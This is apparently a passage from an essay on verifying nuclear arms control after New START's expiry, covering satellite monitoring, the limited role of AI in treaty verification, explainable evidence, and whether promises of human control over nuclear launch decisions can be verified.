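Gottemoeller's treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, let each side inspect the other's bases, and required them to exchange data. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the right to inspect ended when the treaty expired in February 2026. Without inspections, the United States has to rely on what negotiators call national technical means, such as satellites, radars and intercepted signals.

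AI can help with part of verification. Satellites can photograph silos, submarines in port and launchers at their garrisons, and software can count them often and compare the counts over time. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so better image analysis cannot replace on-site inspection. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads.

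The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons in ways that would defeat verification. Without that rule, a state is freer to use covers and decoys, which protect launchers from attack but also make them harder to count. A new agreement could let states protect their launchers and still have them counted, because counting launchers does not require tracking them. A state could show its launchers at their bases a few times a year for others to count, and still hide them in a crisis.

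### Evidence that the accused state can answer

A treaty body has to convince other governments, including friends of the accused state, and the accused state has to be able to reply, whereas a commander needs to convince only himself and his superiors that a truck is a launcher. If the IAEA announced that a neural network had calculated a 97% chance of an undeclared cask movement, the state could fairly ask what the estimate was based on and how often the network was wrong in that particular hall. The IAEA could not answer either question from the score. A dated image of the cask leaving the pond would give the state something specific to explain, perhaps by showing that the cask was empty.

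The IAEA workshop's report similarly describes AI as useful for sorting images and documents but says it cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is keeping its commitments. The report also suggests smaller, more transparent models for some tasks. In practice, AI can do the searching as long as people can understand the evidence it finds without relying on the AI.

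This becomes difficult if the suspicious sign is a pattern that no single image shows, such as a slight change in truck traffic over a year. A person might be unable to explain exactly why the software flagged it. The agency could still use the output as a reason to look more closely, ask the state for an explanation or send an inspector. It could then base any accusation on what it found.

Explaining the evidence has two drawbacks. A state that learns exactly what the software looks for can work out how to avoid it, and intelligence agencies may refuse to release the images behind an accusation. The workshop also noted that generative AI makes convincing fake images and video easy to produce. An accused state could claim that a real image was fake. The verification agency would then need to show where the image came from and that nobody had altered it, which is easier if the image came from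 its own sealed cameras than from a rival government.

### Could anyone verify a promise of human control?

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no means of verifying that others keep humans in control of that decision.

Software is much harder to inspect than missiles. A satellite can photograph a silo, but an automatic launch program can run on a computer that looks like any other. A state could remove the program before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Even a state with no such program would have strong reasons to keep inspectors away from its nuclear command system, because anyone who understood the system well enough to confirm this might also learn how to disable it.

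A state could at least demonstrate that people take part in a launch. It might let foreign officers watch an exercise in which two people have to turn keys before a simulated launch, or explain which steps a person must carry out. This would be evidence about the equipment on display, but it could not rule out a second, hidden way to launch. The Soviet Union, for example, kept its Perimeter system secret for years.

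Human control also depends partly on how people behave. An inspector could confirm that nothing launches until an officer presses a button, but not whether the officer has any source of information besides the computer or would question its warning in a real crisis. The broader American promise, which covers actions "critical to informing" the president's decision, would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to trace information through intelligence systems that no state would open to them.

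An unverified promise can still be useful, because it gives officials an argument against automating a launch and because a leak or a defector could expose a violation. Leaders also have their own reasons for not letting a computer start a nuclear war. These reasons are weakest when a government fears that an enemy could destroy its leaders and its hidden launchers before anyone could give an order, which was the fear behind Perimeter. An agreement that made launchers safer from a first strike might therefore do more to keep humans in control of launches than a promise that nobody can verify.
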